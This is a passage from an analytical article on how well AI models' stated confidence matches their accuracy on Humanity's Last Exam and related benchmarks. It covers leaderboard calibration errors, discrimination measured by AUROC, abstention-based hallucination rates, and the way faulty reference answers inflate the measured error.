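| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 54% | 3% | 5% |

OpenAI's models improved almost fourfold on this measure up to GPT-5 and have stayed level since. Anthropic's have doubled their share since 2024. Google's share fell, although the measure rises when a model's accuracy improves and its doubt stays the same. If Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had kept the 7% doubt of Gemini 1.5 Pro, its share would have risen to 14%.

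### The leaderboard in late November 2026

The comparisons so far depend on which models were named and scored, so the full leaderboard gives a broader picture. In August 2025 it had 33 entries, all of which listed a calibration error. By 24 November 2026, Scale Labs had dropped two of them and added 24, of which 22 list a calibration error.

| Entries | Number | Average accuracy | Average error | Implied confidence |
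|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the board in August 2025 | 33 | 10.1% | 74.2 | 84.3% |
| Added between then and November 2026 | 22 | 29.3% | 52.9 | 82.2% |
| Added, with accuracy above 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5 | 85.7% |

The newer entries have an average error 21 points lower than the older ones, and 19 of those points, about nine-tenths of the improvement, correspond to higher accuracy. Among the eleven strongest entries, implied confidence is slightly higher than the average for all entries in August 2025. These averages are crude, since a model may appear more than once with different settings and some of the later additions are weak models with accuracies under 10%, but a change of a point or two would not alter the result. If the newer models had been well calibrated, the last column would have shown about 29% and 41%.

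(The scores themselves may contain slips. One entry in August 2025 listed an accuracy of 7.24% with a margin of error of ±76 points. Its calibration error was also 76, so someone had evidently put the same number in both columns. That entry is one of the two that have gone.)

Implied confidence now varies more across models. It ranges from 76% to 94% among models with accuracies under 10%, and from about 66% to 97% among those above 30%, so accuracy is now a weaker guide to how overconfident a model is.

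The top of the board shows this well:

| Place | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second | 46.5% | 20 | 66% |
| Third (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

Neither of the two leading scores appears in Wikipedia's list from May, so Scale probably added both after that date. The top model leads by eight points in accuracy, but its calibration is unremarkable. If it had been certain of every answer, its calibration error would have been 45, only six points higher than its actual error. GPT-5.4 Pro is ten points less accurate than the top model, and its calibration error is one point lower.

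The second and third entries are the leaderboard's closest thing to a controlled comparison. Their accuracies differ by only 0.06 points, well within each score's margin of error of about two points, so accuracy can't explain why the second has a calibration error of 20 and the third 51. Even if HLE's scoring program leaves out the most confident answers, the second model's true error would be at most about 28, still more than 20 points below the third's. A model at this level therefore need not be as overconfident as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and developers can reduce calibration error without first raising accuracy.

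The second-placed model's calibration error of 20 doesn't show how its confidence varies between questions. With an accuracy of 46.50%, the model would get the same error by stating 66% confidence for every answer, or 27% for every answer. It could also get 20 if its confidence varied sensibly from question to question but was a little too high on most of them. The accuracy figure is itself odd, because 46.50% of 2,500 questions is 1,162.5. Either someone rounded the score to one decimal place or the model was marked on fewer questions than the other models.

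By the formula for random confidence, a model that picked a random number between 0 and 100 as its confidence in each answer would have a calibration error of about 29 at the accuracies of the top three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the first-placed model both have higher errors than that. Only three of the 53 entries with a calibration error have a lower one than random confidence would give them: the second-placed model, o3, and an entry with slightly lower accuracy than o3 and an error of 39. Random confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. It gives a lower error than most models have only because it averages 50%, which is closer than 80% or 95% to the accuracy of a model that gets less than half the exam right.

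The lowest published error has also fallen more slowly than the averages suggest. In August 2025, the lowest on the board was o3's 34. Fifteen months later, after two dozen new entries, only one model has a lower error. By contrast, nineteen entries on the November board have higher accuracy than o3, seventeen of them added since August 2025.

### New models without a calibration figure

Published scores for the most accurate models of late 2026 often include only accuracy. Scale Labs lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, run at its "xhigh" effort setting, at 46.1% accuracy but does not report its calibration error. The second- and third-placed models have nearly the same accuracy and calibration errors of 20 and 51, so Sonnet 5.5's error could plausibly be anywhere between them.

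Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, reports even higher scores from its own separate tests in *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 61.4%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1%. The firm's ranking does not include calibration. Scale Labs has tested Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra on a visual reasoning benchmark, but those scores don't show how confident either model is in its HLE answers.

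When calibration errors for these models are published, they will almost certainly look good beside the old ones. At 61.4% accuracy, a model that was certain of every answer would have an error of about 39, the same as the current leader's. A model whose confidence averaged 92%, like GPT-4o's, and that was overconfident by a similar amount throughout would have an error of about 31. That would be the second-lowest figure on Scale's board, without any improvement in how the model sets its confidence. Any error above 31 would mean that Opus 5.5's average confidence was higher than GPT-4o's.

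### Changing exams

All these comparisons depend on the questions staying the same. The original HLE has been stable since April 2025. Scale Labs keeps results from the earlier version as HLE-preview and reports that models score about the same on both, so the change of version should not have affected the comparisons much.

HLE-Rolling is designed to change over time, and the Center for AI Safety released its latest version on 17 September 2026. The organisers want researchers to be able to switch to it once leading models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the point at which faulty questions and reference answers stop scores from rising.

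If a model confidently gave the right answer but was marked wrong, correcting the reference answer raises accuracy and lowers calibration error. Replacing an easy question with a harder one from the organisers' reserve lowers accuracy, and it raises calibration error unless the model is also less confident on the harder question.

Changes to the exam can alter a model's calibration error even when the model stays the same, so a reader who sees only the errors could think the model has changed. A hypothetical model that always states 90% confidence and gets half of the original 2,500 questions right has an error of 40 percentage points. If corrections to the exam turn 200 of its wrong answers into right ones, its accuracy rises to 58% and its error falls to 32 points. If the organisers then replace 200 easy questions it got right with hard ones it gets wrong, its accuracy returns to 50% and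 its error to 40 points. The replacements alone would have raised the error to 48 points.

The replacements also partly repeat the original entry check. Questions count as easy once models learn to answer them, so removing them leaves a larger share that models get wrong. Repeated replacement could keep calibration error high for years even if models improved steadily. The difference between a 2025 score on the original exam and a late-2026 score on HLE-Rolling can't be split into accuracy and confidence as shown above, because part of it comes from the change in questions. For a fair comparison over time, researchers would have to rerun the older models on the same dated version of HLE-Rolling as the newer ones and record their confidence as well as their answers.

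On 22 September 2026, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched a third set, HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. High accuracy limits the calibration error that overconfidence can cause. A model with Fable 5.2's accuracy and GPT-4o's average confidence of about 92% would have an error of only about 12 percentage points.

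## Does a higher stated confidence mean a likelier correct answer?

For most models tested in 2026, answers with higher stated confidence are more likely to be correct. The link is strong in some models and barely present in others, and calibration error doesn't measure its strength. Someone with a hundred answers and time to check twenty wants the mistakes to be among the twenty with the lowest confidence. That depends on discrimination, which concerns only the order of the confidence figures, not their size. A model that stated 99% for every right answer and 95% for every wrong one would be badly overconfident on HLE, but a user who knew this pattern could identify every mistake.

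Calibration can improve while discrimination stays the same. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined 554 placements that GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative task, of which 53% were right. The model's confidence, computed from token probabilities, averaged 97%. A statistical correction brought the average down to 53% and cut the ECE from 44 points to 16. The AUROC was 0.64 before the correction and 0.62 after it, so the corrected figures were no more useful for finding mistakes.

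*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which Microsoft-Decision-1 had an ECE of 33 points, mostly from overconfidence, but an AUROC of 0.81. Even with that AUROC, high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that confidence would prove an answer correct only if the AUROC were 1.

### o3 against random numbers

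Han and colleagues ran o3 and o4-mini on HLE in April 2025 and found calibration errors well below those of every earlier model. To check whether the new models were really better calibrated, they compared these errors with those that random confidence figures would give.

| Model | Error with its own confidence | Error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 57 | 39 |
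| o3-mini (text questions only) | 80 | 42 |
| o1 | 83 | 45 |

Three of the four models did far worse than random numbers, and Han and colleagues did not consider o3's two-point advantage significant. (For o3, the formula for random confidence predicts about 41 rather than 36.)

o1 gave most of its answers high confidence, while o3's confidence was spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%. A model needs some range to mark its doubtful answers. Han and colleagues sorted the answers into ten confidence bands of equal width, plotted the accuracy of each, and found no strong visual correlation between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model's accuracy would climb steadily, from almost no right answers in the lowest band to nearly all right in the highest. o3's calibration error was low mainly because its average confidence was closer to its accuracy.

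Random numbers from 0 to 100 are a slightly unfair comparison, though, because their average of 50% is closer to o3's accuracy of 20.3% than o3's own average confidence of 55% is. A better test would shuffle o3's confidence figures among its answers, which would keep the average but remove any link with correctness. If those figures were about as spread out as random ones, the shuffled set should have an error of about 45, compared with the 34 reported for o3. So o3's confidence may have carried some information that the comparison with random numbers didn't show. The unexplained shortfall in the published errors could account for about half of the difference, and an AUROC would have shown whether o3's confidence was related to correctness.

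### The check on easy arithmetic

o3 might simply have been less confident about everything. Han and colleagues tested this on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematical reasoning problems that all four models answer almost perfectly. The other three stated 99% or 100% on average and had errors of 3 or 4. o3 got 96.7% right but averaged only 84% confidence, with an error of 24. Since that error is nearly twice the 13-point gap between accuracy and average confidence, the excess doubt must have been concentrated in some of the answers.

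The researchers saw no obvious pattern in when o3 gave low confidence scores, so they changed the prompt to ask it to explain its confidence score as well as its answer. o3 still gave no explanation, but its scores between 0% and 50% disappeared, its average confidence rose to 90%, and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9. Its accuracy barely changed. Calibration error therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

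All four models were at least less confident on HLE than on GSM8k:

| Model | Fall in accuracy from GSM8k to HLE | Fall in average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 points | 29 points |
| o4-mini | 79 points | 22 points |
| o3-mini | 83 points | 4 points |
| o1 | 88 points | 7 points |

Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are not completely uncalibrated. o3 and o4-mini adjusted their confidence to the exam's difficulty much more than the other two models did, but still far too little. It is also much easier to tell school arithmetic from a specialist's question than to tell which of two specialist questions one has answered wrongly.

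### Discrimination in newer models

Scale Labs' HLE leaderboard reports accuracy and calibration error but not AUROC, so the evidence on newer models comes from other tests. The broadest is in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), which tested 33 models on 1,500 four-option MMLU questions in March and April 2026. Each model gave an answer and a confidence figure from 0 to 100, without being told to reason first.

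The AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, a very small model whose confidence was worthless, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Here are five of the models beside their calibration errors on HLE:

| Model | AUROC on MMLU | Calibration error on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.806 | 46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.800 | 76 (text questions only) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.792 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.765 | 51 |
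| GPT-5.4 | 0.649 | 38 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

The model with the lowest calibration error has the lowest AUROC, and gpt-oss-120b, with by far the highest error, is close to the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to state about 97% confidence on average on HLE, but on MMLU its right answers tended to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The comparison is loose because MMLU is much easier than HLE, the best models make few mistakes on it, and GPT-5.4 is not the same product as GPT-5.4 Pro. It is still a good reason not to choose a model by its calibration error if the aim is to know which answers to check. Across the 33 models, mean AUROC was lower on natural science questions (0.66) than on applied and professional ones (0.75).

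In the first version of his study, Cacioli reported an AUROC of 0.53 for gpt-oss-120b and described the model as an anomaly. But his software had failed to find a stated confidence in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had filled in 50 each time. Without those replies, the AUROC is 0.80, though on only 518 questions. HLE's rule of recording a missing confidence as 100% could distort discrimination in the same way.

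Results also depend on how the researcher asks. Twenty of the models had taken another test, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. A model's AUROC on that test did not predict its AUROC on MMLU (rank correlation 0.00). The two tests also used different questions, so the format may not be the only reason.

AUROC might seem to settle whether newer models judge their answers better, but it can rise for another reason. If a new model stops making the confident mistakes that dragged down its predecessor's score, its AUROC goes up even if it is just as sure of the mistakes that remain. Cacioli separates the two cases by taking the questions that an older model got wrong with at least 70% confidence and looking at what its successor did with them:

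| Older and newer model | Questions | Newer model got right | Change in confidence on those still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 | 160 | 38% | −2.0 points |

Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, the largest increase in the study, almost entirely because Gemma 4 answered most of these questions correctly. Its confidence was barely lower on the ones it still got wrong, and it averaged 91% on 32 questions that only the newer model got wrong.

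Opus 4.5 expressed lower confidence than Opus 4.1, and its AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798. But on questions Opus 4.1 had got wrong, confidence fell by almost exactly the same amount whether Opus 4.5 got them right (from 86% to 78%) or wrong (from 89% to 81%). The drop seems to have reflected how hard these questions were, not which of them Opus 4.5 had answered correctly. This is still an improvement, because confidence that is lower on hard questions than on easy ones gives users some useful information. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, accuracy kept rising but discrimination didn't improve.

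### Confidence in answers drawn from documents

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six newer models on a different kind of work. The models acted as financial analysts and searched a folder of documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. The folder held either only the relevant documents or those documents mixed with many irrelevant ones. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, and 83% were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated at least 90% every time, averaging 99.9%, and 85% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels, and was right 95% of the time when it stated 90% or more and 65% of the time when it stated between 80% and 89%.

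The second condition produced more mistakes, which makes discrimination easier to see. Sánchez sorts the confidence figures into four bands, and treating answers in the same band as ties gives a rough AUROC for each model:

| Model | Answers at 90% or more | Right among those | Right among the others | Rough AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62% | 93% | 43% | 0.85 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 92% | 57% | 0.76 |
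| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 89% | 62% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 80% | 9% | 0.66 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82% | 78% | 55% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96% | 81% | 20% | 0.57 |

Sánchez presents Fable 5 as the model whose confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones, but here Qwen3.8-Max's does so more clearly. A user can apply this by keeping only the answers above some level of confidence. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) calls the resulting rise in accuracy the selective gain, and a risk–coverage curve plots accuracy against the share of answers kept. Keeping only answers at 90% confidence or more gives a gain of 19 points for Qwen3.8-Max but sets aside 38% of its answers. The gain is 8 points for Fable 5 and between 2 and 3 for GPT-5.6-sol, because only five of GPT-5.6-sol's 123 answers fall below 90%, one of which was right.

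GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence below 90% for only five answers, though more of them warranted it. In about 25 cases, the test cut off its search and made it answer with what it had found, and only 44% of those answers were right. It must still have stated 90% or more for at least 20 or so of them.

These results are for finance, not science. Each model made only about 23 to 32 mistakes with a stated confidence, so small differences between models mean little. The grading program also rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million", and any given with high confidence would count as confident mistakes. Under the original marks, 72% of wrong answers across the six models had a stated confidence of 80% or more. A provisional re-marking lowered that to about 50%.

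### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by not answering. HLE's instruction doesn't invite this, but AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, does. As described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, it began with 6,000 short-answer questions in law, health, business, software, the humanities, and science, engineering and mathematics. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model marks each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. Two measures then go beyond accuracy:

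Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. It measures whether the model declines to answer when it is unsure. It doesn't use stated confidence, so it doesn't depend on how a model uses figures such as "90%".

In the first results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude Opus 4.1 was slightly less accurate and had the best net score, because it gave fewer wrong answers. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports the same contrast between two later models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For some of the other models, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' ranking give only two of the three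 measures, but the third follows from the formulas:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 49% | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5 |

The last two rows come from version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones. Net scores fell by about two points on average, too little to affect the comparison.

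GPT-5.5 answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 but was slightly more likely to give a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one. It gave fewer wrong answers overall only because it gave more right ones. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but when only right and wrong answers are counted, about 93% of its answers are right, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1.

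A model can decline to answer more often without stating lower confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net score of 33 in spring 2026 and an accuracy of at most 56%, so its hallucination rate can't have been much above half, well below Gemini 3 Pro's 88%. Yet its implied confidence on HLE was 97%, one percentage point higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. Recalling facts is a different task from solving HLE's problems, but the model evidently could decline to answer when told that this was better than making a mistake, and that ability did not show in the confidence it stated on HLE.

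A low hallucination rate is not enough on its own, because a model can get one by rarely risking a wrong answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, must have done this to get the lowest rate, 1%, in a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis. The net score has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models in the first results. The test also doesn't record what a model would have said when it declined, so it can't show how many right answers the model withheld.

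This makes a fall in the hallucination rate more convincing if accuracy doesn't fall too. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If Astra had declined questions at random, it would have lost right answers along with wrong ones. A change this large is hard to explain unless Astra is better at declining questions it would have got wrong, though new knowledge might have made up for some lost right answers.

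In November 2026 the same approach reached HLE. Artificial Analysis (2026) added an option to decline to the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions, as part of an index for models that choose from fixed options and attach a probability to each. With *p* for the probability of the chosen answer and *c* equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, each question scores

50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²).

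A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 99.5 points, a wrong one at 90% scores 9.5, and a wrong one at 10% scores 49.5. The score equals the average payoff, across all possible thresholds, from acting on an answer only when its confidence is above the threshold, so nobody has to choose a threshold in advance.

The index score adds accuracy to calibration, so it can hide the difference between them. On a set of document tasks in the index, Clef got 36% right with a Brier score of 0.27 (lower is better), and Celeris-1.1 Decision got 24% right with a Brier score of 0.15, which gives them identical index scores. If each model had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence on every task, Clef's Brier score would have improved to 0.23 and Celeris's would have worsened to 0.18. Only Celeris therefore gained by varying its confidence from task to task.

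## How much of the measured error comes from the exam itself?

Faults in HLE account for much less than half of the calibration error. When Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba corrected the questions and reference answers they could resolve, the average error of seven leading models fell from 56 points to 47. Wrong reference answers inflate the error because a correct answer can be marked wrong. The entry check also inflates it because it kept questions that the models of 2024 had failed, including those that models answer confidently but wrongly.

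### Right answers that count as wrong

If a model gives a right answer with 95% confidence but the reference answer is wrong, the answer counts as a confident mistake. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions and 15% of the reference answers are wrong. Suppose also that the wrong reference answers are spread evenly across the exam and that none of them matches a wrong answer from the model.

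| Answers | Stated confidence | Truly right | Marked right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 95% | 380 | 323 | 14.25 points |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 85 | 7.5 points |
| 400 | 10% | 40 | 34 | 1.5 points |

The model's true accuracy is 52%, the same as its average confidence, but its score is 44.2%. Errors in the reference answers cause all of the 7.8-point mean gap between confidence and score, and all of the RMS calibration error of 9.7. They lower measured accuracy most among the model's most confident answers, because more of those answers are correct and can be wrongly marked as incorrect.

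For a group of answers with confidence *c* and true accuracy *a*, a share *e* of wrong references turns the true gap into

measured gap = (*c* − *a*) + *ea*.

The extra term is small for a weak model. At a true accuracy of 3%, wrong references add less than half a point, so they can't account for GPT-4o's error of 89 points. At 50% they add 7.5 points, and if they are spread evenly across the questions, they can't add more than 15.

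*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for recovering the true accuracy, worked out for human graders who sometimes make mistakes. If a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones get the mark, a model with true accuracy *θ* scores

*r* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*), so *θ* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

In the example *s* is 0.85 and *f* is 0, and 44.2% divided by 0.85 gives back the 52%.

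On multiple-choice questions, *f* is above zero because a model can pick the same wrong option that the exam counts as correct. With five options and faulty references that point to a random wrong option, this would happen to 3.75% of the model's wrong answers. Answers it gives with 10% confidence would then score about 12%, so it would look slightly underconfident at the bottom of the scale while still losing 14 points at the top. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which assumes random errors of this kind in the labels used to test classifiers, notes that the calibration error can be corrected without knowing which labels are wrong, using only the average rate of wrong labels in each confidence group. On HLE, though, that rate probably differs between groups because of how the organisers chose the questions.

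### Questions that survived because models failed them

Even a perfectly calibrated model that stated 90% confidence would have a calibration error of 90 points on an exam made up only of questions it had got wrong. Psychologists debated a similar problem with tests of people in the 1990s, when some suggested that people looked overconfident because general-knowledge tests contained too many tricky questions.

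HLE's entry check worked in much this way for the models that took part in it, but it can't account for all of their overconfidence. About 19% of contributors' attempts got past the models. If o1 had been perfectly calibrated on everything contributors tried, and equally confident in every answer, its confidence could have been at most about 81%, because a more confident model would have failed too few questions for 19% to get through. Its average confidence on the surviving questions would then also be at most 81%. If its confidence had varied, that average would be lower, because o1 would more often have failed the questions it was less sure of, so more of them would have survived. For confidence spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average on failed questions would be 33%. o1 averaged 93% on HLE. The looser rule for multiple-choice questions and some wrong reference answers could raise the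 limit a little, and the later human review may have shifted it, but o1 was very probably overconfident on the unfiltered questions too.

HLE's check should affect later models less because they weren't used in it. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested this idea on older language models by filtering question sets against one model at a time. Filtering against a stronger model lowered every model's score, but on average it lowered the filter model's score more than the others'. The check still lowers a later model's score where that model makes the same mistakes as earlier ones. o3-mini wasn't used in HLE's check, but it was nearly as overconfident on the exam as o1, which was.

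Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 513 text-only questions to 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out long after the check. On 85 of the questions (16.6%), all 29 models were wrong. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to extreme difficulty, but models that were only guessing wouldn't all miss so many of the same questions. If 29 models guessed independently among five options, they would all miss about one question in 650, and with ten options about one in 20. So many of the 85 must have either a wrong option that the models tend to choose or a reference answer that is itself wrong.

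The entry check selects for wrong reference answers as well as hard questions. It removes a question if the models' answers match the reference, so a question with a wrong reference can pass even when the models answer it correctly. If only 2.8% of the submissions had contained a wrong reference, and all of these had passed, they would have made up 15% of the questions that reached the reviewers. Many would have been fairly easy, so models would answer them correctly and confidently but be marked wrong. This would raise the measured calibration error more than the evenly spread faults in the worked example.

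### Disputed answers

The human review that followed didn't catch all such cases. Reviewers didn't have to check a question's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. Scale AI paid for error reports until March 2025, and the organisers also had experts audit samples of the questions. Phan and colleagues estimate from these audits that experts disagree with 15.4% of the reference answers in the public set.

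In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit lab that builds AI tools for science, announced that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and counted answers as incorrect or misleading if they conflicted with published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

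In response, the HLE team did its own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count as disagreement, so much of the gap with FutureHouse's 29% may come from how many experts had to object. Phan and colleagues also reply that some questions draw on contributors' hands-on research, which a literature search may not confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These points are a fair defence of particular questions but don't help much with calibration, because a model that gives the answer found in the literature has good grounds for high confidence even if the contributor's lab results differ.

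Some researchers now avoid the disputed questions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of how well models assess themselves, took its 107 biology and 49 chemistry questions from FutureHouse's checked set. No such set exists for physics, so the study's 168 physics questions are a random sample from the original exam and may include more wrong reference answers.

### The HLE-Verified revision

The largest audit, HLE-Verified (Zhai and colleagues, February 2026), reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. Outside specialists first judged each question, its reference answer and the explanation for that answer. Several leading models made eight attempts at each question, and in-house specialists then decided which questions could stand as written, confirming 668.

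For the rest, two outside teams independently proposed repairs wherever they could fix a question without changing what it tested. Models suggested more, and the in-house specialists picked or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain, either because settling them would take unusual assumptions, outside sources or expertise that the team didn't have, or because experts still disagreed.

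Many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which is not scored, so the 46% figure is not the share of HLE questions that had wrong answers. The published scores can be used to estimate roughly how many revisions affect scoring. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the text questions whose wording or reference answer had changed, and by 10 points on all text questions, so the changed questions must make up about 26% of text questions. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on changed questions gives close to 26% for most of the other models too. That is well above the HLE team's 15.4%, but the two figures measure different things, since a revision may fix a typing error that would not lead an expert to dispute the question.

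Among the 1,832 questions that the specialists didn't confirm at the first stage, the faults differ by field:

| Field | Question sound | Reference answer sound |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | over 92% | 59.6% |
| Biology and medicine | over 92% | 58.6% |
| Chemistry | 73.3% | 67.3% |
| Physics | 30.0% | under 30% |
| Engineering, humanities and other | 22–27% | under 30% |

The specialists also found 65.1% of the reference answers sound in computer science. The figures for physics and the fields below it are low mostly because specialists couldn't decide whether about two-thirds to three-quarters of those answers were right. In mathematics and biology they usually could decide, and they found 36.8% and 38.2% of the answers wrong, respectively. If biology and medicine had the exam's average share of unconfirmed questions, 38.2% of those questions would be 28% of all questions in the field,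 very near FutureHouse's estimate.

Most of the faulty reference answers were incorrect, rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Incorrect answers made up 97% of the faulty ones in biology and medicine and about 70% in chemistry. One question described a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of the nerve that moves most of the eye muscles, and its reference answer placed the damage in the reticular formation. The revised answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. A model that had answered "midbrain" with 95% confidence would have looked overconfident on this question until the reference answer was revised.

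Zhai and colleagues give calibration errors before and after the revision, for all text questions and for those whose wording or reference answer had changed:

| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed only, before | Changed only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 32 | 59 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 36 | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 46 | 70 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 46 | 70 | 28 |
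| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 49 | 74 | 45 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 66 | 57 | 79 | 44 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 73 | 63 | 83 | 47 |

Calibration error across all text questions fell by 7 to 10 points, almost exactly as much as accuracy rose. The models' average confidence hardly changed, as expected, because most of the exam had stayed the same.

Models' confidence was about the same on the changed questions as on the others. GPT-5.2's implied confidence on the changed questions was 77% before the revision, compared with 78% on all text questions. A model can't see the reference answer, so it can't detect when that answer is wrong.

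Errors in the question text are different, because the model can detect a missing condition or a conflict between two statements. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence on such questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points after the text was repaired, depending on the model. They suggest that low confidence could help to find flawed questions. The rise is in the right direction but small. Some of these questions had no definite answer before the repair, yet models whose confidence averages about 80% to 97% over the exam probably stayed fairly sure of their answers. Such overconfidence is a calibration error in the model, even though the question was also flawed.

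### How far to trust the repairs

Models tested the original questions, proposed some of the repairs and helped to check the results. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output as supporting evidence and left the final decisions to human experts. But experts who see several models agree on an answer may favour it. If a new reference answer repeats a mistake that the models share and are confident in, the revision raises measured accuracy and hides real overconfidence.

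After the revision, Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% of the changed questions right but, by the same arithmetic as before, only about 24% of the text questions that hadn't changed. The figures are 52% and 40% for GPT-5.2, and 49% and 48% for Gemini 3 Pro. The changed questions are thus unusually easy for the weaker models. This would happen if the specialists had drifted towards the models' answers, but also if the entry check had let in easy questions with wrong reference answers, so the pattern doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

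One of the repairs is open to dispute. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asked what share of proposals the target accepts if both are the same model. The original answer was "less than 1", because the two steps use different computing routines on the chip, which round slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. An engineer who had tested this might well prefer the original answer, and the HLE team says it wanted to test this sort of hands-on knowledge.

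The team also has a conflict of interest, because its employer makes the Qwen models, but the results show no sign that it mattered. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's calibration error fell by 9 points, the average for the seven models, and its accuracy gain was average or slightly below.

An independent test by Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, used the 668 confirmed questions. Their system breaks a solution into small steps and releases the answer only if AI judges accept every step. It completed 185 text questions and released 105 answers, nine of which disagreed with the reference. A panel of four AI systems consistently favored the new answer in two of the nine cases and the reference in one, and reached no stable verdict on the other six. Two to eight of these 105 references (roughly 2% to 8%) are therefore doubtful, even in the cleanest part of the exam.

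Saldivar and Slivinski also had Claude Opus score each of the 185 answers from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be right. The 105 highest scores were all about 0.90 or above, and 97 of those answers (92%) matched the reference, so confidence was close to accuracy at the top of the scale. This is encouraging, but the system that produced the answers could search the web and got 83.8% right, which left little room for overconfidence. Opus was also judging finished answers rather than stating its confidence while answering.

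### The overconfidence that remains

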